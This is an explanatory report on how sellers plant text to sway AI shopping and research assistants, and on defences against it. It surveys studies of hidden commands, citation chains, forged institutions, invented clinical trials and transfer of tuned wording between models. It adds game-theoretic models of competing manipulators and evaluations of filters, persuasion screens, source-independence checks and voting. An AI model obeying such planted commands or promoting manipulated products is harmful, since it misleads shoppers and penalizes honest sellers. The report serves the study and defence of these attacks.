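Two firms could rent the same model and still get different recommendations because they had written different software around it. Zhang and colleagues' three agents all used GPT-4o-mini, but after exposure to the planted text they mentioned the invented product at rates from 38% to 51%. Chen and colleagues ran three models both in their own test software and in OpenClaw. With Gemini 3 Flash, the forged institution succeeded 31.8 percentage points more often in OpenClaw than in the test software, but with DeepSeek V4 Flash it succeeded 11.4 points less often.

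### More alike than chance would make them?

Computer scientists call it "algorithmic monoculture" when many organizations rely on the same or very similar algorithms. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) with the formal theory. They showed that a shared scoring method can look best to each organization yet leave society worse off than less accurate but independent judgements would, because everyone makes the same mistakes. A firm that chooses the best available backend model may be acting sensibly for its own customers while making another firm's assistant less useful as a check.

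Monoculture can also lead to the same people or companies losing out everywhere. *Monoculture Robust Learning* describes a "component-sharing hypothesis" that using the same models or training data makes such exclusion worse. An honest new coffee-machine maker could be excluded this way if many assistants used a model biased against its name.

Models from different companies can make similar errors too. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions whose outcomes were known. Each error was the model's probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The models' errors were very strongly correlated, with coefficients of 0.74 to 0.82. Suggested causes include overlapping training data, similar training for helpfulness and similar designs.

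These correlations are weaker evidence of a shared flaw than they appear. Suppose two forecasters answer 50% to every question because the future is hard to predict. Both are 0.5 too low whenever the event happens and 0.5 too high whenever it doesn't, so their errors have a correlation of 1, even if they have nothing else in common. Some models may also have seen the outcomes of some questions in training. And forecasting is a different task from judging an invented product review.

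*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expects from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares.

For example, the appendix to SearchGEO reports how many of the 264 attacks misled both models in pairs from the same company. The last two columns below are calculations from the published rates, based on different assumptions about how many attacks would mislead both models by chance.

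| Models | Attacks that misled each | Attacks that misled both | Expected by chance | Expected by chance within each type of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash | 56 and 68 | 33 | 14 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 56 and 83 | 38 | 18 | 34 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3 Flash | 68 and 83 | 49 | 21 | 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and V4 Flash | 24 and 53 | 19 | 5 | 11 |

Hidden commands hardly ever worked on any model, while citation chains often did, so even unrelated models would tend to fail on the same attacks. The simpler calculation does not account for this. For the Gemini pair, it gives an expected overlap of 56 × 68 ÷ 264 = 14, far below the actual 33. Doing the calculation separately for each of the six types of attack raises the expected overlap to 29. Most of the Gemini models' apparent similarity therefore comes from a weakness to the same methods, and only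 a little could come from particular texts or questions. The DeepSeek models still failed together more often than this explains, although the numbers are small.

In Luo and Chen's test, the same approach worked on different companies' models. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended 40.4% of the fake brands and Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended 49.8%. If their choices were unrelated, both models would have recommended the same 20% of the brands. Some product categories were easier to fake than others, but allowing for this raises the expected overlap only to 23%. The true overlap could be higher if some products within a category were easier to fake for both models.

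### Wording tuned on one model

A seller can tune a text against one model and hope that it works on others. Caville and colleagues tested whether such edits carry over, using ones that had moved a restaurant or tour operator to first place in a Claude model's recommendations. They gave the edited pages to a second Claude model, with the other pages unchanged.

For a question about vegan pizza restaurants, edits tuned on the smaller model, Haiku 4.5, put the restaurant first in every repeat on Haiku but in only 17.5% of repeats on Sonnet 5. Edits tuned on Sonnet put it first in 83.3% of repeats on Sonnet and in every repeat on Haiku. For a question about wildlife tours, the success rate of edits tuned on Haiku similarly fell from 92% on Haiku to 22% on Sonnet. The researchers couldn't test edits tuned on Sonnet against Haiku for that question because the pages were too long for Haiku.

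*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) found the same asymmetry with commands that divert web agents from their tasks. On average, attacks also succeeded against another model on 82.5% of the tasks where they had succeeded against GPT-5. For tasks where they had succeeded against DeepSeek-R1, a less robust model, the figure was 39.1%. A seller who wants one text to work widely would therefore do better to tune it against the most resistant assistant available. But a weak model that follows most commands will also follow most of those that worked on GPT-5, so a high transfer rate doesn't always mean that a text exploits a weakness the two models share.

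Text that aims to improve a product's rank seems to transfer less reliably between companies' models. The text that Xing and colleagues tuned on a small Llama model had little effect on GPT-5.1, while Pfrommer and colleagues' 2024 commands for GPT-4 Turbo kept much of their effect on Perplexity's Sonar. Tang and colleagues' StealthRank texts seem unlikely to sway many assistants, since a one-word change could undo their effect even on the original model.

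### Reusing the method instead of the text

Attack methods seem to transfer between models more easily than exact wording does. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents running on 13 models. Some general strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on models from several families. But the researchers also published 95 attacks that worked on Alibaba's Qwen model and failed on every closed model. The competition's attacks involved harmful actions, not recommendations, and the organizers note that participants could adapt a successful attack for other models, which may exaggerate how well the strategies transfer.

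Invented evidence also works across firms. In SearchGEO, the citation chain produced at least one endorsement from 12 of the 13 models, with success rates from 2.3% to 75%. A seller can reuse the chain's structure for any product and put different versions on the sites each assistant draws on most. This takes more work than posting one comment, but a language model can write the versions in minutes.

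At least one commercial vendor sells its services per assistant. When Liu and colleagues bought their campaign, the vendor asked which assistants they wanted to target and charged $14 for one. Even for one assistant, the vendor used several posts and sites, so it evidently wasn't relying on a single text.

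## What happens when every seller manipulates

If the maker of the Brewline 4 can buy a campaign for $14, so can every other espresso machine maker. Most of the experiments described so far had one manipulating seller and several honest ones. Other sellers will copy a campaign that works, which changes what each seller gains and what assistants tell shoppers.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose the Brewline has one rival, and assistants' recommendations bring the two makers a combined $100,000 in profit a month. A campaign of planted text costs $5,000 a month and works 80% of the time. If only one maker has a working campaign, it gets the whole $100,000. If neither does, each gets $50,000. If both do, each gets $25,000, because some shoppers get bad advice and stop asking assistants, which halves the total. The table gives average monthly profits in this invented example.

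| | Rival holds back | Rival manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| **Brewline holds back** | $50,000 each | Brewline $10,000, rival $85,000 |
| **Brewline manipulates** | Brewline $85,000, rival $10,000 | $29,000 each |

Manipulating raises the Brewline's profit from $50,000 to $85,000 if the rival doesn't manipulate, and from $10,000 to $29,000 if it does. The rival has the same incentive. But when both manipulate, each earns $29,000 instead of the $50,000 it would earn if neither did. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two prisoners who each get a shorter sentence by betraying the other, although both would do better if neither talked.

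The loss arises because campaigns cost money and shrink the market. If campaigns were free and shoppers never lost trust, two makers that both manipulated would still earn $50,000 each.

### Several attackers on live assistants

Nestaas and colleagues also tested what happens when several sellers put hidden commands in their pages. They asked Bing Copilot, and Claude 3 Opus through Perplexity, to recommend one of four invented products, and varied how many of the four product pages contained a command. Adding a command to a product's page got that product recommended more often, no matter how many rival pages already had one. But as more pages contained commands, recommendations for all the products fell below their level when no page had one. Claude 3 Opus often declined to recommend anything when several pages contained commands.

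The pattern generally held when the researchers reworded the question, asked for five cameras instead of four, or added real cameras and books to the choice, though its severity varied by model. In the tests with books, when an assistant recommended only one, that book's page almost always contained a command, so a shopper who wanted a single answer would usually have got an attacker's product.

Some of the commands included accusations that rivals deceived or threatened users, which helps explain why honest sellers' products lost out. Ordinary search optimization offers few ways to lower a competitor's ranking, but an assistant reads all the pages together, so text on one page can change how it treats the others.

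Honest sellers sometimes won even when several competitors manipulated the assistant. When the researchers offered Claude 3 Opus several news plugins, it normally chose a neutral one that drew on many providers. A single attacking plugin could override this preference, but when several attacked, Claude went back to the neutral plugin or chose none.

These results come from early 2024 models, and the leading models now ignore most hidden commands. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* adds that the experiments show how texts interfere with one another after an assistant retrieves them, but not what stable outcome competition on the open web would reach.

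### When restraint can last

Sellers meet in the same market month after month, so one that manipulates today may face retaliation tomorrow. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, modelled two sellers in this position. Each holds back until the other attacks, and then attacks forever. Restraint can last if:

δ ≥ (p − 2c) ÷ (p + (1 − β) × p²)

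Here p is the chance that an attack succeeds, and c is its cost per period as a share of the whole market's value. β is the share of that value left when both attacks succeed. δ measures patience. A seller with a δ of 0.9 values a dollar of next period's profit at 90 cents today.

The table above uses Hu's formulas with p = 0.8, c = 0.05 and β = 0.5. The threshold for holding back is (0.8 − 0.1) ÷ (0.8 + 0.5 × 0.64) = 0.625. Attacking first earns the Brewline's maker an extra $35,000 in one month, then costs it $21,000 in every later month. If the maker values next month's dollar at 62.5 cents or more, holding back is at least as profitable as attacking.

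Milder retaliation deters less. If the rival attacks for only one month and then stops, the threshold rises to 1 − 2c ÷ p, or 0.875. If the attack has a one-time cost instead of a monthly one, as when a seller writes a fake review and leaves it up, the threshold under permanent retaliation is 0.69.

Ordinary firms are far more patient than this. A company that discounts future profits by 10% a year has a monthly δ of about 0.99, so the model predicts that established rivals would easily restrain each other. But the model assumes that each seller sees at the end of every period whether the other attacked, whereas real sellers see only changes in answers and traffic. Hu acknowledges that this is the best case for restraint. The model also assumes that the two sellers start with equal shares, but an unknown seller that gets no recommendations without manipulation has nothing to lose from retaliation.

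Hu finds that making attacks less successful can make them more attractive. In the example, cutting the success rate from 80% to 50% raises the threshold for δ from 0.625 to 0.64. The first month's gain falls from $35,000 to $20,000, but the monthly cost of retaliation falls by a slightly larger proportion, from $21,000 to $11,250. A seller with a δ of 0.63 would attack under the stronger defence but not the weaker one. At a success rate of 10% or less, sellers have no reason to attack, because an attack brings no gain even in the first month.

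The effect is much larger when attacks are nearly free. Hu takes $15 as the lowest of several published costs for developing such text. In a $100,000 market, a $15 attack that works 2% of the time would bring in about $985 in the first month, and if the sellers attacked each other, each would lose only $25 a month. The threshold for restraint is 0.98, compared with 0.71 for a $15 attack that works 80% of the time. When attacks are cheap, strong defences could therefore lead to more attacks than weak defences, although each attack would do far less damage. The result also requires retaliation to be permanent. If retaliation lasts one month and the cost is fixed, a lower success rate always makes restraint easier.

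Hu also calls some defences "futile". If sellers can choose how strong an attack to mount, a medium-strength attack may be the most profitable, and a defence that stops only stronger attacks would then change nothing. But the calculation assumes that the rival retaliates at the same medium strength, which the first attacker could not count on.

Raising the cost of attacking makes restraint easier in every version of the model. *E-GEO* offers some evidence that this can be done for shopping assistants. A simple instruction to flag questionable content put blatant manipulation at a disadvantage, and the automatic optimizer tended towards more ordinary prose.

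### Competition without commands

Honest optimization also loses value as it spreads. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) gave a model ten product descriptions at a time and varied how many sellers, from one to all ten, improved theirs. Even a seller who optimized alone gained little. The best method, a summary at the top of the description, moved a retail product up by an average of 0.36 places, while putting the product first in the text the model read moved it up by 2.77. As more sellers adopted the same method, the average gain shrank towards zero, partly because ten sellers cannot all move up the same list. When they all optimize, they spend money and end up roughly where they started.

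A seller that doesn't manipulate can fall behind sellers that do. *Beyond the Vacuum* tested pages competing in groups of five. An untouched page got about 20% of the visibility when nobody optimized, and it averaged 18% across tests in which zero to four of its rivals optimized. When all four rivals optimized, a page that used just one standard method, such as adding quotations, scored lower than an untouched page did when nobody optimized.

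Software built for the study picked combinations of methods to suit the competing pages, and it raised the page's share to 33% when no rivals had optimized. But a measure of faithfulness to the original page fell from 8.3 to 4.9. The drop suggests that competition rewards sellers for adding material that wasn't there before. It doesn't prove that the software made things up, because the measure doesn't distinguish invented statistics from true ones.

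### Known brands and newcomers

In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) tested competition between a famous brand and unknown ones. They gave GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash lists of ten skincare products, one real and nine invented. When the price, rating, number of reviews and ingredients were identical, the models recommended the real brand in all 670 valid trials. The same happened with USB cables and batteries.

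This advantage was complete but easy to overcome. In head-to-head comparisons, the researchers estimate that an unknown skincare product would win half the time with a rating 0.075 stars higher, a price 7% lower or 1.6 times as many reviews. When the products were otherwise identical, it won 73% of comparisons if its description cited an invented clinical trial, compared with about 4% without one. With a claim of limited stock, it won only 12%. Exaggeration could backfire, as Claude chose the unknown product 55% of the time with a moderate claim of scientific backing but 9% with an extravagant one.

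Chu and Hou then gave the moderate claim to one, three, six or all nine of the invented brands and kept the known brand's description neutral. The table shows how often the models recommended each.

| Newcomers making the claim | Known brand | Each newcomer making it | Each newcomer not making it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | – | 0% |
| 1 | 19.8% | 80.2% | 0% |
| 3 | 55.0% | 15.0% | 0% |
| 6 | 75.4% | 4.1% | 0% |
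| 9 | 93.8% | 0.7% | – |

When all nine newcomers cited a trial, their combined share fell from 80% to 6%. The claim no longer set any of them apart, and the models mostly went back to recommending the familiar brand. A newcomer with a genuine trial would presumably have been overlooked among the fake claims.

Newcomers that made no claim got no recommendations in 1,414 trials. They also got none when nobody optimized, so they lost nothing by abstaining. This complicates Chu and Hou's conclusion that brands may have to optimize or become invisible. Newcomers did slightly better when every brand optimized (0.7%) than when none did (0%), so the contest isn't a strict prisoner's dilemma unless the campaigns cost more than that small gain is worth. The products were also identical, whereas a real newcomer might have a better rating or a lower price.

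The known brand's advantage also depends on the search that supplies products to the models. In a small test, the researchers used a search that ranked products by how closely their descriptions matched the meaning of the question, regardless of fame. The known brand ranked 8.5th out of ten on average. When the search passed on only five products and nobody made the claim, the known brand was never among them.

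### When the shop exploits the same biases

Competition among sellers also depends on who ranks their products. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, Affonso (2026) simulated a shop with six sellers and one shopping agent, without using a language model. The agent followed a formula that gave extra weight to position, badges and manipulative descriptions. Affonso set these weights from experiments on real models. The shop and the sellers learned by trial and error which tactics earned them the most. Affonso measured consumers' benefit as the quality of the chosen product minus its price.

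| Who learned to exploit the agent | Change in consumers' benefit |
|---|---|
| Shop only | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Shop and sellers | −37.1% |

Adding the separate effects would give a loss of 17.4%, less than half the actual figure. Affonso calls this "vertical tacit collusion", because the shop and the sellers harm consumers together without communicating. The shop learns to sell the top positions, so poor products can appear where manipulative descriptions work best.

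Sellers' manipulation helped consumers when the shop ranked by quality, because better sellers earned higher margins and spent more on their descriptions. The assumption that better sellers spend more is doubtful now that a language model can write persuasive copy for almost nothing. In further runs with fixed ranking rules, manipulation harmed consumers only when the shop ranked entirely by payment. It still left them better off when payments had two-thirds of the weight in the ranking.

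Most of the harm came from the agent's position bias. Consumers lost 29.4% with that bias alone, while sellers' manipulation alone, without the bias, left them better off. Affonso varied the simulation in 82 ways and found that the effect disappeared only when the agent had no biases. But real agents' position biases vary, so the size of the loss depends on the numbers chosen for the simulation and is not an estimate for any actual shop.

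### Who loses, and who might gain

Shoppers lose when an assistant recommends a worse product, or gives no recommendation because the pages look manipulated. They may also lose useful information if a model learns to discount all claims of clinical testing, including the true ones.

Honest sellers either lose recommendations to sellers who cheat, or they pay to keep up. Tang and colleagues, who traced the Chinese network of promotional accounts, note that most brands cannot keep placing articles across many platforms themselves, so agencies sell this as a service. The agencies can profit from competing brands even though the brands' efforts cancel out.

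Assistant makers lose if users stop trusting the answers. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that users want neutral advice, assistant makers want to give good answers, and retailers want sales and hire agencies to get them. Assistant makers must choose between following manipulated pages and refusing to answer, and either choice may send users to a competitor.

The main argument for optimization, which has some merit, is that it helps unknown sellers compete. If assistants choose the famous brand whenever products look alike, a new company needs some way to stand out, and Nestaas and colleagues found that manipulation let invented cameras compete with Nikon and Fujifilm.

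But bad newcomers can use the same methods, and the advantage fades quickly as others copy them. In Chu and Hou's test, it fell by more than four-fifths when two more newcomers copied the first. Results outside the laboratory are also less encouraging. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) reports a test in which assistants had to find and rank optimized product pages published for 80 brands. Part of the overall gain survived, but most brands' own gains did not, so a small company that pays for optimization may well get nothing for its money.

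The argument is also stronger for accurate information than for made-up claims. A slightly better rating or lower price was enough to beat the famous brand in many of Chu and Hou's comparisons, so a newcomer with a real advantage may only need to state it clearly. A company whose product is only as good as the famous one has no such advantage and has the most to gain from making one up.

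## Filters and source checks, and what they cost

An assistant's developer can counter planted text before it reaches the model, while the model reads it, or after the model has written its answer. Any of these defences can let planted text through or discard honest text, such as an owner's complaint about a leaking water tank or an accurate page from a small company.

### Leaving out whole sites

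The simplest defence is to ignore sites where anyone can post. Zhang and colleagues, who added advertising sentences to Reddit threads and similar pages, tried this on Co-STORM, one of the three research agents in their study. They blocked eight sites, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and ran all 176 questions with and without the block. Because their attack relied on those sites, the block was certain to stop it, so they measured what the reports lost.

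Report quality appeared to drop very little. Co-STORM retrieved 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5 and ran no extra searches to replace the missing ones. A grading model scored the reports for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average fell from 4.30 to 4.26 on a five-point scale. But the researchers distrust this measure because such scores mostly reflect how well the backend model writes up whatever it has read. A report on espresso machines could score just as well without the forum post in which an owner says the pump failed after a year.

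The block also misses sites that accept posts but aren't on its fixed list, and it doesn't cover a seller's own website. The BBC reporter needed only his own website to get his hot-dog title. Other agents might lose more from the block than Co-STORM did. OmniThink, for example, retrieves far fewer pages even before any are blocked.

### Filtering by wording

A filter can instead keep the site and reject individual texts that read oddly, usually by measuring perplexity (how hard the words are to predict). This can catch gibberish, but Zhang and colleagues planted fluent sentences. They compared 300 snippets containing planted text with 300 unaltered snippets of the same length, using three measures of this kind. On all three, the planted snippets looked slightly more normal than the unaltered ones. With ordinary perplexity, a random planted snippet would score as more normal than a random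 unaltered one about two-thirds of the time.

Planted text has slightly lower perplexity than real forum posts, probably because a language model wrote it and models tend to produce words that other models would predict. Real posts are full of slang, typos and half-finished sentences, so a filter that rejected high-perplexity text would discard more real posts than planted ones. A filter that rejected low-perplexity text would penalize people who write clearly, and it would still miss many planted posts because the difference is small.

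Tests on product listings gave a similar result. *SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested a perplexity filter on text from CORE, the method that writes arguments and invented reviews for product listings. The filter caught 3% of the arguments and 5% of the reviews. With a threshold chosen on other data, it caught 22% of the more awkward texts released by the StealthRank researchers. Perplexity is still worth checking because the check takes little compute and forces attackers to write readable text, although most of them now do that anyway.

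### Asking a second model

A second language model can check each result for signs of manipulation. Zhang and colleagues calculated how many extra model calls this would require for their three agents, but did not test its accuracy. Screening every result would increase model calls by 33% to 61%. Screening only user-generated pages would increase them by 7% to 11%, but would miss planted text anywhere else. A small purpose-built classifier would need less computing power, but they point out that nobody has a labelled collection of planted and genuine posts to train it on.

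Yu and colleagues tested accuracy on product listings and web passages. Their screening model scores each text for five persuasion devices: long lists of credentials, claims that everyone is buying the product, false urgency, attacks on rivals, and a story that leads the reader to a verdict. One high score is usually enough to flag a text. The system then moves it to the bottom of the ranking and records the reason so the seller can appeal.

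The screen caught 90% of CORE's arguments and 96% of its invented reviews, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. The researchers used 120 product searches to compare the screen with two cruder defences that change every listing.

| Defence | Successful attacks blocked | Honest listings pushed out of the top three | Extra model calls per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite every listing in neutral language | 98 of 105 | 4.0% | 10 |
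| Cut every description to 500 characters | 104 of 105 | 4.5% | None |
| Screen for persuasion | 104 of 105 | 0.6% | 10 |

The third column understates the harm because most honest listings were never in the top three. The 120 searches had at most 360 top-three places, so shortening every description took away at least 13% of the places honest sellers held. Still, a simple length limit gives a lot of protection to a shop that can't afford ten extra model calls per search.

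When manipulation is rare, even a screen with a low rate of false alarms can flag more honest listings than manipulated ones. Suppose 100 of a shop's 100,000 listings contain invented reviews of this kind. The screen would catch about 96 of them and also flag about 1,200 honest listings, or 12 for each manipulated one. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* warns that strict filters against promotion may penalize small publishers that are legitimately describing their own products.

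The screen is designed not to check whether a claim is true. When Yu and colleagues had a model add invented quotations to listings, the screen flagged 70% of those listings, but it flagged only 13% of listings with added citations and 3% of those with added statistics. It also missed nearly all the listings that named every conceivable use for a product. It would probably miss an invented test score for the Brewline 4 if the score were stated in a flat tone.

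The headline figures are probably optimistic for other reasons too. The same small model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the attacks, ranked the products and did the screening, although a larger model from the same family gave similar results. In one of the researchers' early attempts to get around the screen, it caught only 26% of texts that used persuasion too gently for any one device to stand out. They left a full test against an attacker who knows how the screen works to future research. On web passages, where a sales pitch is less obvious, the screen caught only half of the arguments. The researchers also have a commercial interest, since their affiliations include TopCited.ai, the CORE-linked optimization platform that already uses the screen.

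### Removing copies and tracing authors

None of these filters checks whether several pages come from the same person. Metales and colleagues found that copies of a news report make some models more likely to treat it as true. To counter this, they tested software that groups reports that seem to copy one another and shows the model only the earliest in each group.

Comparing the wording linked 92% of lightly edited reprints to the original, but none of the versions that three language models had reworded. The researchers therefore added a test based on names, dates, figures and quotations, which a rewrite tends to keep:

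Novelty = items in the later report that are missing from the earlier one ÷ all items in the later report

If a later report contains ten such items and eight of them were already in the earlier one, its novelty is 0.2. A report that scores below 0.4 counts as a copy. This test caught 91% of the rewrites by one model, and 74% when that model also added invented details. It wrongly flagged one of 100 independent reports of the same event. But it caught only 17% of the articles that journalists had reworked from a shared source such as a press release, because journalists usually add names and figures of their own.

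The researchers then inserted true and false claims into real news articles. The table shows the share of false claims that the phi4 model accepted.

| How the false claim spread | All reports shown | One report per group |
|---|---|---|
| Word-for-word copies | 57% | 9% |
| Versions reworded by a language model | 67% | 14% |
| Reworded versions with invented details | 67% | 34% |
| Two sources that coordinate without copying | 62% | 61% |

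The first result makes the software look better than it should, because the researchers had also used it to find the copied articles. The side effect was small for phi4, which accepted 2 percentage points fewer true claims. Llama 3.2 accepted 10 points fewer, because repetition had also made it more likely to accept true claims.

The last row is most relevant to planted product reviews, such as the three pages in SearchGEO's false-agreement attack. If a seller writes each page separately, there is no copying to detect. Chen and colleagues, who designed that attack, recommend checking whether sources are independent and where a chain of citations begins, but they tested neither check.

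Detecting whether pages share an author requires evidence from outside the text. Metales and colleagues suggest checking who owns each site, when the pages appeared and whether they share errors, but did not use these signals in their experiments. The researchers who traced the Chinese network of promotional accounts showed that common authorship can be detected, but doing so for every search, before the assistant answers, would be much harder.

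A model can also judge from the pages themselves whether sources are independent. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) sets out a rule that passes an answer only if its sources trace back to at least two separate origins. Two channels of one company count as one origin, while a report and an analysis that adds its own checking count as two. The rule should catch SearchGEO's citation chain if the grader follows the links back to the forged authority, but it would not catch a seller who invents two laboratories to serve as separate origins.

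Merging related sources also discards real evidence unless the sources are pure copies. In one case, Shao and colleagues calculated that three agreeing reports from a single source provided as much evidence as 1.7 independent ones.

### Reading each source separately

Another approach is to limit how much any one bad page can affect the final answer. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, had the model answer the question several times, using a different page or small group of pages each time, and then combined the answers. A planted page can then corrupt only its own group's answer.

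In the simplest version, each page gets one vote. The result is safe if:

Lead of the top answer among honest pages > number of planted pages

Suppose a search returns ten pages about the world's highest mountain, one of them planted. If seven of the genuine pages give Everest as the answer and two give K2, Everest leads by five votes, and nothing on the planted page can change the winner. For free-text answers, the researchers count keywords instead of whole answers. Each answer can add only one to a keyword's count, so repeating a name 50 times on a page has no more effect than mentioning it once.

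On one set of factual questions, the method answered 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. For 38% of the questions, the researchers could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote. Their tests mostly assumed that one page in ten was bad. Against two known attacks, the method cut their success rate from over 90% to about 10%.

Voting suits factual questions, where honest sources tend to give the same answer, but it is less reliable for product recommendations because good reviewers often disagree. If three of ten pages about espresso machines are planted to promote the Brewline, the seven honest ones might give two votes each to two machines and one vote each to three others. The Brewline would then win with three votes.

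Reading each page separately also makes it harder to compare products. One page may give a coffee machine's price, another a test result and a third the cost of repairs, and the model needs all three together to compare machines. Counting how many pages name each product would also favour famous brands, since more pages mention them. An assistant might still use voting for factual parts of the comparison, such as whether a machine has a built-in grinder.

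Xiang and colleagues note that methods of this kind can work only when useful honest pages outnumber malicious ones. Such methods therefore cannot work for a new product whose maker has written every page about it.

### Warnings and learned rules

Developers can also tell the model to be careful. Chen and colleagues added a warning to the standing instructions of three backend models, telling them to rank sources by reliability, confirm each claim with two or three independent sources and treat all web content as potentially hostile. They also ran the same models, without the warning, in OpenClaw's standard agent software. The table shows how often the models endorsed the invented product, averaged over all six attacks.

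| Backend model | No defence | Warning | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The warning helped all three models, but it removed only about a fifth of Gemini's endorsements, compared with nearly two-thirds of MiniMax's. The warning calls for independent sources, but three planted pages of different types appear to meet that requirement. OpenClaw helped two models and made Gemini slightly worse, mainly because Gemini became much more likely to trust a forged institution. The researchers did not identify which part of OpenClaw caused this, so a developer would have to test each combination of model and software.

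Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, replaced the fixed warning with rules learned from examples. Their system, GEO Defender, has two parts. The first is a small model that reorders search results before the backend model sees them. The researchers showed it pairs of pages and trained it to prefer an original page to a version that a GEO method had rewritten. They also trained it to prefer other relevant pages to the rewritten one, so that it would not just memorize the pairs. The training adjusts a correction to the usual ranking:

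Correction = log(page's ranking probability after training ÷ its probability before)

A page whose probability falls from 0.20 to 0.05 has a correction of about −1.4. Training pushes the corrections for rewritten pages below those for honest pages. It also keeps the corrections for honest pages close together, so their relative order changes little.

The second part is a list of written rules that goes into the backend model's prompt, so the model needs no retraining. To develop the rules, the backend model first answers practice questions. An analysing model then compares the answers that relied on rewritten pages, or ignored too many honest ones, with the answers that avoided both mistakes. It uses the comparison to add, refine, merge or delete rules. The rules describe warning signs, signs that a page is honest after all, and cases where a rule does not apply.

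Li and colleagues built the system from 36 examples and tested it on 616 others with five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each question came with ten pages, one of them rewritten. An attack counted as successful if the answer used the rewritten page as a source, which is closer to a citation than to an endorsement. The last column compares the use of honest pages in these answers with their use when no page had been rewritten.

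| Defence | Answers using the rewritten page | Use of honest pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 87.8% |
| Perplexity filter | 50.0% | 87.7% |
| Fixed warning | 47.0% | 83.3% |
| GEO Defender | 6.2% | 94.1% |

The fixed warning had its largest effect on GPT-5.5, where attack success fell from 45% to 36%. But that model's use of honest pages also fell, from 90% to 72%, so much of the gain came from relying less on all pages. When the researchers used the learned rules alone on GPT-5.5, attack success fell to 10%, but the model used honest pages only 78% as much as in the clean answers. The reordering model also cut attack success to 10% and kept the use of honest pages at 99%.

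The drop from 50% to 6.2% is impressive, and the system also worked on four rewriting methods not seen in training. But the rewritten pages in this test kept the facts of the originals, so the system learned to demote optimized pages whether or not they misled anyone. It may also demote them too far. If an answer used only one of ten equally good pages, each page would appear in 10% of answers, more than the 6.2% in this test.

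An honest company that adds clear statistics to its product page might therefore lose visibility, while an unpolished page with a false claim might keep it. The main experiments also left out attackers who adapt their writing to the defence, and sets of planted pages that support one another. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* describes another reordering system, GRADA, which uses the relations between documents and reduces the success of some attacks by up to about 80%, with a limited loss of accuracy.

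### Checking the finished report

The last chance to catch planted text is after the model has written its answer. Zhang and colleagues measured how similar each report that named their invented product was to a clean report, one written without planted text, on the same question. For comparison, they measured the similarity between clean reports on different questions about the same topic.

On a similarity scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the manipulated reports scored 0.86 to 0.89 against their clean versions, while the clean reports scored 0.72 to 0.80 against one another. A filter that looks for unusual reports would therefore let the manipulated ones through. The attack usually adds or changes only a small part of a long report, and the agent writes that part in the same style as the rest.

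The comparison is somewhat unfair to the filter, because reports on different questions differ more. Two clean reports on the same question would have been a better baseline. But a real assistant would have no clean report to compare with, since it can't know which of its sources contain planted text.

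## What platforms and the law forbid

Planted text that gets past an assistant's filters may still break a search engine's rules or the law. A search engine can demote or remove a site without going to court or proving that anyone lost money. Violating consumer law can lead to fines and compensation, but legislators wrote most of that law before AI assistants existed.

### Google's rules for AI answers

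Google used to define search spam as content meant to deceive users or manipulate its systems "in order to rank highly". A seller who only wanted a mention in an AI answer could argue that this didn't apply. The current definition adds "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses in Google Search", which doesn't cover text aimed only at ChatGPT. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) reported the change on May 15 and quoted Google's explanation that it wanted to clarify that the policies already covered all of Search. That includes AI Overviews (the summaries above the ordinary results) and AI Mode.

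Many of Google's examples of spam apply to planted text. Hidden text includes white text on a white background and text with a font size of zero, but not text meant for screen readers. Mass-produced pages that add nothing for readers are "scaled content abuse", whether a person or a program wrote them. Spammy forum posts and blog comments are user-generated spam. Google's examples don't include self-ranking lists or prompt injection, but Google reserves the right to act against any spam it detects, and it decides what counts as manipulation.

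Google treats buying a link to improve a page's ranking as spam unless the site marks the link with a tag that denies it ranking credit. The tag is in the page's code, so a site can comply without telling readers that anybody paid. The link rule doesn't cover a paid mention without a link, such as "highest-rated for sciatica" on another company's blog.

Google also forbids automated queries without its permission. A seller therefore breaks the rules by using a program to send AI Mode the same question hundreds of times to test planted text, even if the text is honest.

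A site that breaks Google's rules may rank lower or disappear from its search results. Because Google's AI features pick pages through its ordinary ranking, a demotion should also reduce the chance that planted text reaches the model. Some sites publish third-party content mainly to exploit their own good ranking, such as payday-loan reviews on an educational site. Google may penalize those pages, but in the European Economic Area it only ranks them separately from the rest of the site.

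In October 2026 Google added guidance for sites that publish other people's content. The guidance now covers tools that let users publish shared pages, AI-generated content or web apps, according to *Google Updates User-Generated Spam Guidance To Specify Tools & More* (Schwartz, 2026). Google advises these services to keep pages out of search by default if users only share them by link. It also recommends alerts for sudden jumps in new public pages, or for a few users creating a large share of them. Such alerts might catch an agency that posts hundreds of articles, but would not catch one 13-word comment in an old Reddit thread.

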